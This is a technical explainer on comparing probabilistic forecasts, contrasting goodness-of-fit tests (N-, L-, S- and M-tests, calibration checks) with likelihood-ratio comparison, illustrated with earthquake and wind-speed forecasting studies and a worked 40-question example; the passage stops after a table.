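# Comparing two probabilistic forecasts: the ratio test, and why goodness-of-fit tests are weak for choosing between models

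## Two questions about a forecast: does it fit, and does it beat its rival?

A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome of a future event a probability. For example, a weather service might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. The forecast can also take the form of an expected number of events. If a seismologist expects 0.3 earthquakes above a certain size in a district next month, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual description of events that occur independently at a steady rate), then the chance of none is 74%, of exactly one 22%, and of two or more 4%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that probabilistic forecasts are used in meteorology, flood protection, epidemiology, energy and financial risk management. Seismologists have little alternative. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake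 forecasts* (2024) calls earthquake forecasts "unavoidably probabilistic" because the physics is complex and poorly understood.

No single outcome can refute a 70% forecast of rain, since a dry day should follow such a forecast three times in ten. Evaluation therefore needs many outcomes, which can be used in two kinds of test. A consistency test checks whether the outcomes would be unusual if a forecast were true. A comparison test scores two forecasts on the same outcomes to see which did better. Large evaluations use both. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) checked 51,625 next-day forecasts from 27 models against the earthquakes that followed, and separately compared the models with a reference model whose rates never change. The two tests can give opposite results,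 so the distinction matters when choosing between forecasts.

### Forty questions, two forecasts

Suppose two forecasters answer the same 40 yes/no questions. Forecast A, the sharp forecast, gives a 90% chance to each of the first 20 events and a 10% chance to each of the other 20. Forecast B, the even-odds forecast, gives every event a 50% chance.

| | First 20 events | Second 20 events |
|---|---|---|
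| Sharp forecast (A) | 90% each | 10% each |
| Even-odds forecast (B) | 50% each | 50% each |
| Events that happened | 16 | 4 |

Forecast A had 8 misses, meaning events where the outcome it rated less likely occurred. Four events it put at 90% did not happen, and four it put at 10% did. Forecast B had no misses in this sense because it put every event at 50%.

The likelihood of a forecast is the probability it gave to what then happened. If A gave an event 90%, its likelihood on that question is 0.9 if the event occurred and 0.1 if it did not. The likelihood for the whole set is the product of the 40 individual likelihoods, assuming the questions are independent. A gave 0.9 to the actual outcome 32 times and 0.1 to it 8 times, so its likelihood is 0.9³² × 0.1⁸, or about 3.4 in ten billion. B's is 0.5⁴⁰, or about 9 in ten trillion. A likelihood this small is not in itself evidence against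 a forecast, since any particular sequence of 40 answers is improbable under almost any forecast.

Products of this kind are awkward to handle, so statisticians take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood. It is zero for a forecaster who gave 100% to everything that happened and negative for everyone else, so values closer to zero are better.

- Forecast A: 32 ln 0.9 + 8 ln 0.1 = −3.37 − 18.42 = **−21.79**
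- Forecast B: 40 ln 0.5 = **−27.73**

A is ahead by 5.93 on the log scale, so it gave this record of outcomes about 380 times the probability that B gave it. This does not mean A is 380 times as likely to be true. A likelihood is the probability of the data given the hypothesis, but people often read it as the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn about this confusion in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

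A's 8 misses account for −18.42 of its −21.79 total, although they are only a fifth of the questions. Each additional miss in place of a correct lean would lower A's total by ln 9, or 2.20, while B's total would be −27.73 whatever the outcomes. A would therefore still have been ahead with 10 misses, at −26.19, but behind with 11, at −28.38.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which Stark (2016) describes in *The Value of p-Values* as the explanation being assessed. In a medical trial, the null hypothesis is usually that the treatment makes no difference. For a forecast, it may be that the forecast is right, or that a simpler explanation of events is right.

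How impressive a successful prediction looks can depend on the choice of null. *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, a 1996 paper by the seismologist David Jackson, gives the example of a prediction that an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more would strike within a year in a box that included all of California. Earthquakes of that size struck the area about 1.5 times a year. If they came at random at that rate, the prediction would have had a 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, chance of coming true without any theory behind it.

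The p-value measures how poorly the outcomes fit the null hypothesis. It is the probability of a result at least as far from expectation as the one that occurred, if the null and every other assumption in the calculation were true. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten independent events, and three happen when one was expected. If the 10% is right, three or more will happen 7% of the time, which makes the p-value 0.07. Researchers commonly reject a null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so they would not reject this forecast.

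The sum is easy to do by hand for ten identical questions, but for more complicated forecasts analysts use simulated outcomes. For each question, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the event as having happened if the number is below the forecast probability. One pass through all the questions gives one imaginary record of what could happen if the forecast were true. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, generated 100,000 such records for each hypothesis they tested. In the ten-question case, about 7,000 of every 100,000 records would contain three or more events, and that share is again the p-value. Jackson points out that the method's precision depends on the number of simulations, not on the number or type of regions in the forecast, but that a simulation is harder to document and verify than a formula.

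Passing the test is only weak support for a forecast, however. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* introduces the American Statistical Association's statement, which says that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. In the example of the ten events, a rival who gave each one a 30% chance would have given the actual record nearly five times the probability that the 10% forecaster gave it. The test did not show this because it did not use the rival's forecasts.

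Power is the probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis. Suppose the true chance of each of the ten events is 30%, so the 10% forecast is wrong by a factor of three. At the 0.05 level, the test rejects the forecast only if four or more events happen. That occurs 35% of the time when the true chances are 30%, so the test fails to reject this badly wrong forecast about two times in three. With a hundred events instead of ten, the same test would detect the same error more than 99% of the time. A result of "not rejected" is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the test's power. Greenland and colleagues observe that a large p-value often indicates only that the data are insufficient to distinguish among many competing hypotheses.

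### Scores that reward honesty

Comparing forecasters requires a score, and some natural-looking scores reward dishonesty. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster who knows the true chance can lower their expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by stating 100% instead of 70%.

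A proper scoring rule removes the incentive because its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Squaring the distance makes the penalty above proper. The honest forecast of 70% then has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for either 90% or 50%, and 0.30 for 100%. This is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, in 1950 he became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the score, as does Prophet Arena, a platform for evaluating language models' forecasts that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes.

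The other standard choice is the logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses. It is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so the totals of −21.79 and −27.73 are already scores under a proper rule. The log-likelihood therefore measures how much probability a hypothesis assigned to the data and also grades a forecaster, whether or not anyone believes the forecast is literally true.

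### Self-consistency and direct comparison

In a 1996 paper, Jackson classified the three tests then available for earthquake predictions. The N-test uses the total number of events, and the L-test uses the log-likelihood of the outcomes. The R-test, or ratio test, uses the log of the ratio of two hypotheses' likelihoods, which is one log-likelihood minus the other. Jackson called the N-test and L-test "purely self-consistency tests" and described only the R-test as "a direct comparison of two hypotheses".

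The likelihood test, or L-test, is a self-consistency test, although it uses the same log-likelihoods that we compare in the 40-question example. It would compare A's −21.79 with the log-likelihoods A obtains on outcomes simulated from A, and B's −27.73 with those B obtains on outcomes simulated from B. It never compares the two scores with each other, and Jackson noted that either, neither or both hypotheses might fail it. The ratio test starts from the gap of 5.93 between the scores, which is meaningful only because both forecasts were scored on the same outcomes.

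Rong and colleagues tested a 1991 forecast by the seismologist Stuart Nishenko for 98 zones around the Pacific Rim. It rested on the seismic gap hypothesis, the idea that a stretch of plate boundary becomes more dangerous the longer it has gone without a large earthquake. The rival was a null hypothesis under which earthquakes occur at random, at rates estimated from past activity. When the researchers counted earthquakes down to half a magnitude unit below the size Nishenko had specified, both hypotheses passed the number test and failed the likelihood test, so those results gave no reason to prefer either. The ratio test did distinguish between them, rejecting the gap hypothesis at the 95% confidence level but not the null hypothesis.

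In that case there was an obvious candidate for the null hypothesis. In classical practice, nobody accepts a new hypothesis until the data have rejected the null, because the null is considered simpler and so more believable to begin with. Jackson was sceptical, arguing that people do not always agree on which of two hypotheses is simpler. His own procedure gave the null no preference except, optionally, to break ties.

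The difficulty became practical in the 2000s, when seismologists set up a forecasting contest for California with models built on deliberately different assumptions. Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007) wrote the statistical rules in *Earthquake likelihood model testing*. They explained that an ordinary likelihood test needs a valid null hypothesis for a challenger to beat, and their project had no accepted one. The models were "equipollent", of equal standing. They therefore planned to check each model's consistency with the observed earthquakes and, separately, to compare all pairs of models. The project's successor still separates the two evaluations. In *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) tell its users that the consistency tests "should not be used to compare models against each other", and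 provide other tools for that purpose.

### Three questions to keep apart

Jackson separates tests of one forecast from tests that compare two. When choosing between forecasts, it helps to divide the second group further, according to what we are willing to assume about the truth.

The consistency question is whether a single forecast could be true. If A's probabilities were exactly right, we would expect about 4 misses in 40 questions, but A had 8. A was either overconfident or unlucky, and a consistency test measures how unlikely so many misses would be if its probabilities were right. The test doesn't assess B, and both forecasts could be tenable, or neither.

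*If one of these two forecasts is true, which one do the outcomes support?* Here the likelihood ratio is the natural measure. Someone who was certain that either A or B was correct, and who began with no preference between them, should now put the odds at about 380 to 1 on A. But that conclusion leans heavily on the word "certain". The events in the example happened 80% of the time in one group and 20% of the time in the other, which is neither A's 90 and 10 nor B's 50 and 50. A forecast of 80% and 20% would have had a log-likelihood of −20.02, better than either. (Nobody made that forecast, and choosing it after seeing the outcomes is cheating, but it does suggest that the truth may lie outside the pair.)

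*If neither is true, which one scores better on average?* Even when both forecasts are false, one can be more useful than the other. Suppose the real chances are 80% and 20%. Then A is overconfident, but its expected log-likelihood is −0.54 per question against B's −0.69, so A is better. If the real chances are 70% and 30%, A still favors the likelier outcome on every question, but its expected log-likelihood drops to −0.76, and B is better despite being uninformative. We therefore want to know whether the true average difference in score is above or below zero, or whether 40 questions are too few to tell.

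In practice, both forecasts are usually imperfect, because few people who issue forecasts of earthquakes or elections would claim that their probabilities are exactly right. This is also when the choice of score matters most. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who states the true probabilities will come out ahead in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with an infinite amount of data.

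## Checking one forecast on its own

The standard consistency tests for forecasts of events come from earthquake research. Seismologists have refined them in the California contest and in its successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Each test calculates a different number from the outcomes and compares it with the values it would take if the forecast were true.

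### The number test

The N-test has four steps:

1. Add up the forecast: the expected numbers in all the bins, or the probabilities of all the yes/no events.
2. Find the distribution of the total if the forecast is true. If the count in each bin is Poisson and independent of the others, the total is Poisson too. For yes/no events, simulate it.
3. Calculate the probability of at least as many events as occurred, and the probability of at most as many.
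4. Reject the forecast if either probability is below 0.025.

The test is two-sided because a forecast can be too high or too low, so the threshold on each side is 0.025, half of the usual 0.05. Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2009) applied it to past data in *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*. Their model forecast a mean of 33.55 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in five years, and 25 occurred from 2004 to 2008. A Poisson distribution with that mean gives 25 or fewer a probability of 0.08, which is above 0.025, so the forecast passed.

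An earlier version of the test used only the probability of at most as many events as were observed, and rejected a forecast when it was below 0.025 or above 0.975. In *Likelihood-based Tests for Evaluating Space-Rate-Magnitude Earthquake Forecasts*, Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades (2010) pointed out a flaw in this rule. Suppose the expected number of events is 0.0015 and none occur. The probability of at most zero events is 0.9985, so the old rule rejects the forecast even though the most likely outcome occurred. Using separate probabilities for "at least as many" and "at most as many" solves the problem, because the probability of at least zero events is 1.

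In the 40-question example, the probabilities add up to 20 under both forecasts and 20 events happened, so both pass. The test allows a narrower range for A than for B, because the number of events varies less when the chances are 90% and 10% than when they are all 50%. It would reject A if there were fewer than 16 events or more than 24, and B if there were fewer than 14 or more than 26. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 would have given a range of 12 to 29, but it is a poor approximation when individual probabilities are this large. Jackson recommends simulation as the more robust method.

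The N-test does not depend on which events happened. If the 20 events that happened had been exactly the ones to which A assigned 10%, A would have given the wrong outcome the higher probability on every question and still passed.

### The likelihood test

The L-test takes account of which events happened, because it uses the log-likelihood of the whole record. For yes/no events the formula is

L = Σ [ c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p) ]

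where p is the stated probability of an event, and c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For Poisson counts in bins it is

L = Σ ( −λ + ω ln λ − ln ω! )

where λ is the expected number in a bin, ω is the observed number, and ω! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to ω (with 0! equal to 1). A district with an expected 0.3 earthquakes contributes −0.30 to the sum if there are none, −1.50 if there is one, and −3.40 if there are two.

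The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate L for the outcomes that occurred.
2. Simulate a full set of outcomes from the forecast, and calculate L for that set with the same formula.
3. Repeat the simulation many times. Werner and colleagues used 10,000 sets.
4. Reject the forecast if the observed L is below 95% of the simulated values.

The simulations are necessary because a log-likelihood has no natural scale. In the Californian case above, the observed L was −172.8, and about 97.5% of the simulated values were no higher. The test is one-sided, so the forecast passed. A very high L may still mean that the forecast spreads its probability too widely, so Heinrich, Schneider and colleagues (2019) recommend a two-sided test in *Validation of point process forecasts*.

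### The L-test on the sharp and even-odds forecasts

For the sharp forecast, L depends only on the number of misses. If A's probabilities are right, each question has a 10% chance of a miss, so we can calculate the distribution exactly instead of simulating it.

| Misses | A's log-likelihood | Chance of at least this many misses if A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −13.00 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −17.40 | 0.21 |
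| 7 | −19.59 | 0.10 |
| **8 (observed)** | **−21.79** | **0.042** |
| 9 | −23.99 | 0.015 |

The observed value is lower than 95.8% of the values that A would produce if it were true, so A fails at the 0.05 level.

A failed narrowly. It would have passed with one miss fewer, or with the lower cut-off of 0.025 that Werner and colleagues used for the L-test. There is a case for the lower cut-off when a forecast faces several tests, because a true forecast that takes two independent tests at the 0.05 level has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least one. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) therefore reported results at both 0.05 and 0.025 in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*.

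The result also depends on how the probability is calculated. Jackson notes that L is approximately normally distributed under a few simple assumptions. For A, the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.018, less than half the exact figure, so it greatly overstates the evidence against A. In *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models*, Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010) propose calculating the probability exactly for a version of the L-test when there are few earthquakes, and using an approximation based on the normal distribution when there are many.

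The L-test has no power against B, the even-odds forecast, however wrong B is. B's log-likelihood is −27.73 whatever the outcomes, so the observed value is never below any of the simulated ones and B always passes.

This result depends on how the test treats ties. Jackson rejects a forecast only if the observed L is strictly less than 95% of the simulated values, so ties count in the forecast's favor. In their main definition, Heinrich and colleagues instead take the share of simulated values strictly below the observed one and reject the forecast if that share is too small. For B the share is always zero, so B would always fail. Under either convention, the outcomes don't affect whether B passes. Ties hardly matter for forecasts with many different probabilities, but anyone testing a forecast with only a few should check which convention the software uses.

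### Separating number, place and size

A forecast can pass the L-test because it predicts too many events. Suppose a forecast expects 0.02 earthquakes in each of 1,000 equal cells, or 20 in total, but only 10 occur, all in different cells. The N-test rejects the forecast, since the chance of 10 or fewer is about 1%. But each earthquake lowers L by 3.9, because the natural logarithm of 0.02 is −3.9. The observed L is about −59, while the simulated sets, with 20 earthquakes on average, have values around −98. The observed value is at least as high as more than 99% of the simulated ones, so the L-test passes a forecast of twice as many earthquakes as occurred. On a less uniform map, the same surplus could hide a poor forecast of where earthquakes occur.

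The conditional L-test corrects this by giving every simulated set the same number of events as the real record. The computer places each event in a bin at random, with probability proportional to that bin's forecast rate, and compares the simulated values of L with the observed value. The result then depends on where the events fell and how large they were, and no longer on their total number.

Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010) ran both versions of the L-test in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, using Italian earthquakes from 1998 to 2002. One forecast failed the ordinary test, and four failed the conditional one. A forecast based on Italy's official seismic hazard model predicted more earthquakes than occurred, and it passed the ordinary test but failed the conditional one. Another forecast predicted too few earthquakes. It failed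 the ordinary test but passed the conditional one, which suggests that its error was in the number of earthquakes and not in their distribution.

Conditioning makes little difference to forecast A, whose expected total was exactly right. Among simulated records with exactly 20 events, 4.3% contain 8 or more misses, compared with 4.2% of all records.

Zechar and colleagues proposed two further tests, one for the forecast's locations and one for its magnitudes. In the spatial test, or S-test, the analyst sums the expected numbers over all magnitudes in each map cell and rescales the map so that its total equals the observed number. The analyst then proceeds as in the conditional L-test, but uses only the locations. The magnitude test, or M-test, follows the same steps but sums over all map cells in each magnitude bin and uses only the magnitudes.

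| Test | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| N-test | Total number of events | Locations and magnitudes |
| L-test | Number, locations and magnitudes together | Nothing, but the number often dominates |
| Conditional L-test | Locations and magnitudes | Total number |
| S-test | Locations | Total number and magnitudes |
| M-test | Magnitudes | Total number and locations |

A forecast can pass the combined test but fail a test of one component. Zechar and colleagues found that a forecast could look consistent overall with the earthquakes in the first half of the California contest even though its spatial component was not.

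The M-test is usually the least informative of the five. Most earthquake models take their magnitudes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude. Models that share this law get nearly the same M-test result, and Bayona and colleagues left the test out of their 2022 evaluation because it could not distinguish between the models.

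### Quantities on a continuous scale

Many forecasts give a probability distribution for a quantity such as a temperature or a price. The usual consistency check for these forecasts is the probability integral transform, which replaces each outcome with the probability the forecast gave to values at or below it. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the temperature turns out to be 16 degrees, the transformed value is 0.84, because the forecast gave a probability of 84% to 16 degrees or less.

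If the forecasts are right, the transformed values are uniform, so a tenth fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This holds even if the forecast distribution changes every day, so analysts can pool days with very different forecasts. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecast distributions are too narrow, and too many near the middle mean they are too wide. A histogram of the values that slopes from one end to the other indicates forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

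The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can check whether the transformed values are uniform. For each number between 0 and 1, it compares the share of transformed values at or below that number with the share expected under uniformity, which is the number itself. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares.

Suppose the true standard deviation of the temperature is 2 degrees, not 1. About 26% of temperatures will fall below the forecast's 10th percentile and another 26% above its 90th, and the largest gap will be 0.16 in the long run. At the 0.05 level, the test rejects the forecast when the largest gap exceeds about 0.13 with 100 independent forecasts or 0.26 with 25, so it would usually detect the error with 100 forecasts and usually miss it with 25.

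The same idea works for a series of consistency tests. The N-test's probability of at most as many events as were observed is itself a transformed value, so a year of daily forecasts yields 365 of them. floatCSEP, a program for running earthquake forecasting experiments, includes a calibration test that compares such a series with the uniform distribution. Because counts are whole numbers, even a perfect forecast doesn't produce uniform values. For a day with an expected 0.0015 earthquakes, the transformed value is almost always 0.9985. The usual remedy is to pick a random point between the probability of fewer events than observed and the probability of at most that many. When no earthquake occurs, that range is 0 to 0.9985.

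### What a failure is good for

Savran, Bayona and colleagues (2022) describe CSEP's testing software in *pyCSEP*. They say that in practice they use consistency tests as diagnostic tools, to indicate how far a forecast disagrees with the observations. A failed test is most useful when it helps find the part of the model that is wrong.

In the Italian evaluation, for example, three related forecasts failed the S-test but passed the M-test, so the fault lay in their maps. Werner and colleagues traced it to the very low background rate that the models used in about half of all cells. In two of the forecasts, this rate was around one earthquake per hundred million cells in five years. When a magnitude 5.4 earthquake north of Sicily occurred in a background cell, those two forecasts scored about 11.5 log units lower on it than a uniform map, which had a rate of about one per thousand cells. Seven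 of the other nine earthquakes fell in cells where the forecasts had higher rates than the uniform map, but these gains did not make up the loss. The diagnosis suggests raising the background rate.

A rate of zero is worse still. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if an earthquake occurs where the forecast rate is zero, no success elsewhere can offset it. One Italian forecast treated earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 as impossible in a cell in western Sicily, although the 1968 Belice earthquake had struck there with a magnitude of 6.39. The maximum magnitude for that cell may have been too low, or the problem may have come from the magnitude scale, since the modelers had calibrated the forecast on the wrong one. Five of the other eleven forecasts in the evaluation had the same error, and all six overpredicted the number of earthquakes as a result. A forecast can therefore fail a test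 because of a clerical error as well as a false theory.

*Residual Analysis for Earthquake Forecast Models* (2012) notes that when a test rejects a forecast, the result does not typically show where or when the model fits poorly, or how to improve it. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) reviews methods that produce a map instead of a single number. One of them, thinning, randomly keeps each observed earthquake with a probability inversely proportional to the forecast rate at its location, and deletes the rest. If the forecast is right, the remaining earthquakes will be spread evenly. A cluster of them marks a place where the forecast rate was too low.

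Forecast A's misses fell evenly across the two groups of events, so its probabilities look too extreme in both directions. A forecaster who changed them to 80% and 20% would need new questions to test the revision.

### Events that cluster

The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent, but earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so their numbers vary more from one period to the next than they would under a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, but Werner and colleagues counted Italian earthquakes in 20 five-year periods and found a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.7. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the 95% range of the Poisson distribution, when only one would be expected to.

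A forecast with the right average will therefore fail the N-test too often. The Californian forecast failed in 10 of 24 five-year periods. The periods overlapped, so the ten failures were not independent. The 1992 Landers earthquake, for example, falls in five of the periods. But some periods had too many earthquakes for the forecast and others too few, and no single average would have passed the test in all of them.

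A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the variance. Werner and colleagues kept the Californian average of 33.55 and set the variance at 368, based on the record since 1932. The revised forecast passed in all 24 periods. This is weak evidence for it, because the variance came partly from the same years and a wider distribution is harder to reject. The approach is also inconsistent, as Werner and colleagues acknowledge, because independent Poisson counts in the bins cannot add up to a negative binomial total.

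Clusters also distort the spatial tests. In December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 to 5.6 struck the same map cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, on a single day. Under one leading model, the Poisson log-likelihood for that cell was about −20. Each earthquake lowered it by about 6, as though it were independent of the other two, and the factorial term lowered it by nearly 2 more. Over ten years, only six of the 7,682 cells had more than one earthquake, but those six accounted for 39% of the model's total score.

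Bayona and colleagues replaced each cell's earthquake count with a yes/no record of whether any earthquake occurred. The Poisson probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), so the yes/no formula applies directly. The Hawthorne cell's score improved to about −6, but the model still failed the S-test, so clustering within cells was not its only problem.

Another approach drops the Poisson assumption. Modelers submit thousands of earthquake catalogs simulated with their model, including aftershocks, and the tests compare the real catalog with these. Savran and colleagues' software supports N-, S- and M-tests of this kind.

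### Errors in the recorded data

Recorded magnitudes are estimates. One way errors in them can affect a test is by changing the outcomes, since an earthquake near the minimum magnitude may be wrongly counted or left out. To measure this effect, Zechar and colleagues randomly altered the observed catalog many times, within the likely errors, and recalculated the test results each time.

Errors also enter through the forecast, because aftershock models use the magnitudes of recent earthquakes as inputs and are very sensitive to them. Under a common assumption, each extra unit of magnitude multiplies the expected number of aftershocks by ten. Overstating a magnitude by 0.3 then doubles the expected number, while understating it by 0.3 only halves it. Magnitude errors that are symmetric around zero therefore raise forecasts on average.

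Werner and Sornette (2007) measured the effect in *Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments* by building a mock testing center. They simulated a catalog of earthquakes in an area about the size of California and used an aftershock model to calculate the true daily rates for a year. They then drew the "observed" earthquake counts from Poisson distributions with these rates, as the tests assume. To make the forecasts, they made ten copies of the original catalog, added random errors to the magnitudes in each, and calculated a forecast from each copy. Every forecast used the true model and the true parameters, so only the input data were wrong.

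| Average size of the magnitude errors | Forecasts that failed the N-test, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |

Werner and Sornette estimated that errors in real catalogs typically average between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.1 the effect was small. After testing another 50 forecasts, they found 10 failures in 60, slightly more than they expected at their 90% confidence level. At 0.2, nearly every forecast failed because it was too high. The drop from nine failures to seven at 0.3 suggests that ten forecasts are too few for precise rates, but the results still show that a correct model can fail because of errors in its input data.

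The L-test was much less sensitive. It rejected none of the ten forecasts at 0.1 or 0.2, and one at 0.3. That forecast had passed the N-test because its daily errors roughly cancelled over the year, but the log-likelihood penalizes each bad day separately.

Werner and Sornette think a longer test would not help, because each day's forecast would still contain fresh errors. They recommend that modelers submit a full probability distribution for each bin, wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in their data. This would make the stated confidence levels meaningful, but it would also let a modeler pass the test by submitting distributions so wide that almost any outcome fits. To guard against this, they suggest the likelihood-ratio test, which can reject an overly wide forecast in favor of a sharper, accurate one.

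## Why passing a check does not make a forecast the better one

In the 40-question example, the sharp forecast failed the L-test and the even-odds forecast passed it, although the sharp forecast gave the actual outcomes about 380 times as much probability. Real forecasts produce similar results. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, found that two forecasts from the US Geological Survey passed every consistency test in each of two five-year periods, yet a rival outperformed them in the second. This can happen in several separate ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

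### Calibrated forecasts can carry little information

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies with which things happen. That takes very little knowledge. The even-odds forecast is perfectly calibrated on the 40 questions, because it gave every event 50% and half of them happened. The sharp forecast is not, because only 80% of the events it put at 90% happened. It still has the better log-likelihood because it separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. (Some forecasters can even achieve calibration by strategy, without knowing anything about the events.)

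Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated forecasts. Each time, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ stands for everything that anyone could know about the current state of the atmosphere. There are four forecasters:

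- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution, with mean μ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes two normal distributions in equal parts. One has its center at μ and the other a full unit above or below it, at random.
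- Hamill's forecaster, which comes from an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, knows μ but picks one of three flawed forecasts at random. One is half a unit too high, one is half a unit too low, and one has the right center but a variance of 1.69.

All four pass the uniformity check because the histograms of their transformed values are essentially flat. Their prediction intervals also contain about the right share of outcomes. A lower log score is better.

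| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

If a normal forecast correctly describes the outcomes given what the forecaster knows, its expected log score is ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½, where σ² is its variance. This is 1.42 for the ideal forecaster, whose variance is 1, and 1.77 for the climatological forecaster, whose variance is 2. The difference is exactly ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 per observation. After 40 observations the expected gap is 13.9, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about a million.

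More data would not help a test reject the climatological forecast, because the forecast is true. To anyone who doesn't know μ, the outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, as the forecaster says. A test that uses only this forecast and the outcomes will therefore reject it no more often than it rejects any other true forecast. The forecaster lacks information about μ, and only a comparison with a forecaster who has that information can reveal this.

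Hamill's forecaster, by contrast, gets each individual forecast wrong, but the errors nearly cancel when the uniformity check pools them. In the long run, the share of transformed values below any point differs from the uniform share by at most 0.0032. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need roughly 180,000 forecasts for a gap that small to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend that forecasters maximize sharpness subject to calibration, but the sharpest of several calibrated forecasts is not always the best. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, so it depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. In one of Gneiting and colleagues' examples, the true standard deviation alternates between 1 on odd days and 0.1 on even days. A forecaster can pass the uniformity check with forecasts whose average variance is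 about a third smaller than the true average. These forecasts are too narrow on odd days and too wide on even days, and the two errors cancel exactly in the check. A proper score penalizes both errors because it evaluates each forecast against its own outcome before averaging.

Calibration was also an unreliable guide to skill in real forecasts of wind speed. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts for the Stateline wind energy center, on the border between Oregon and Washington. The persistence method took the latest wind speed and added a spread based on its 19 most recent errors. The autoregressive method was a standard time-series model. The regime-switching method also used measurements from two other weather towers. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for continuous quantities, where lower is better.

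| Method | Histogram of transformed values | Average width of the 90% interval (m/s) | Score (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Flat | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | Humped in the middle | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | Flat | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive forecasts scored better than the persistence forecasts, although only the persistence forecasts looked calibrated. Someone choosing between the two with the uniformity check would have picked the worse one. Both would have failed a stricter check, because their transformed values were correlated over several hours in ways that ideal forecasts would not produce. Gneiting and colleagues point out that several earlier comparisons of economic and financial models had relied on the uniformity check, together with the accuracy of single-number forecasts. They mainly recommend assessing sharpness as well, particularly when the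 goal is to rank forecasts.

### Vague forecasts do better on the L-test

The L-test has its own bias. Heinrich and colleagues call the share of simulated log-likelihoods below the observed one the quantile score, and they prove that it is not a proper score. A larger share therefore does not necessarily mean a better forecast.

Their theorem applies to forecasts that rank the possible outcomes in the same order, from most to least likely. One forecast is more uniform than another if its most likely outcome has no more probability than the other's, its two most likely outcomes together have no more than the other's two, and so on. Under the theorem, the more uniform forecast has an expected quantile score at least as good as the other's, even if the other is closer to the truth. A forecast strictly more uniform than the truth has a strictly better expected score than the truth.

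The 40-question example fits the theorem's conditions. Suppose several forecasters agree on which side of each question is likelier but differ in their confidence. All of them rank the possible records of 40 answers by the number of misses, and the less confident forecasters are the more uniform ones. With the 8 misses that occurred, their results are as follows:

| Stated chances | Expected misses | Log-likelihood | L-test p-value (chance of at least 8 misses) |
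|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (the sharp forecast) | 4 | −21.79 | 0.042 |
| 80% and 20% | 8 | −20.02 | 0.56 |
| 70% and 30% | 12 | −21.05 | 0.94 |
| 60% and 40% | 16 | −23.68 | 0.998 |

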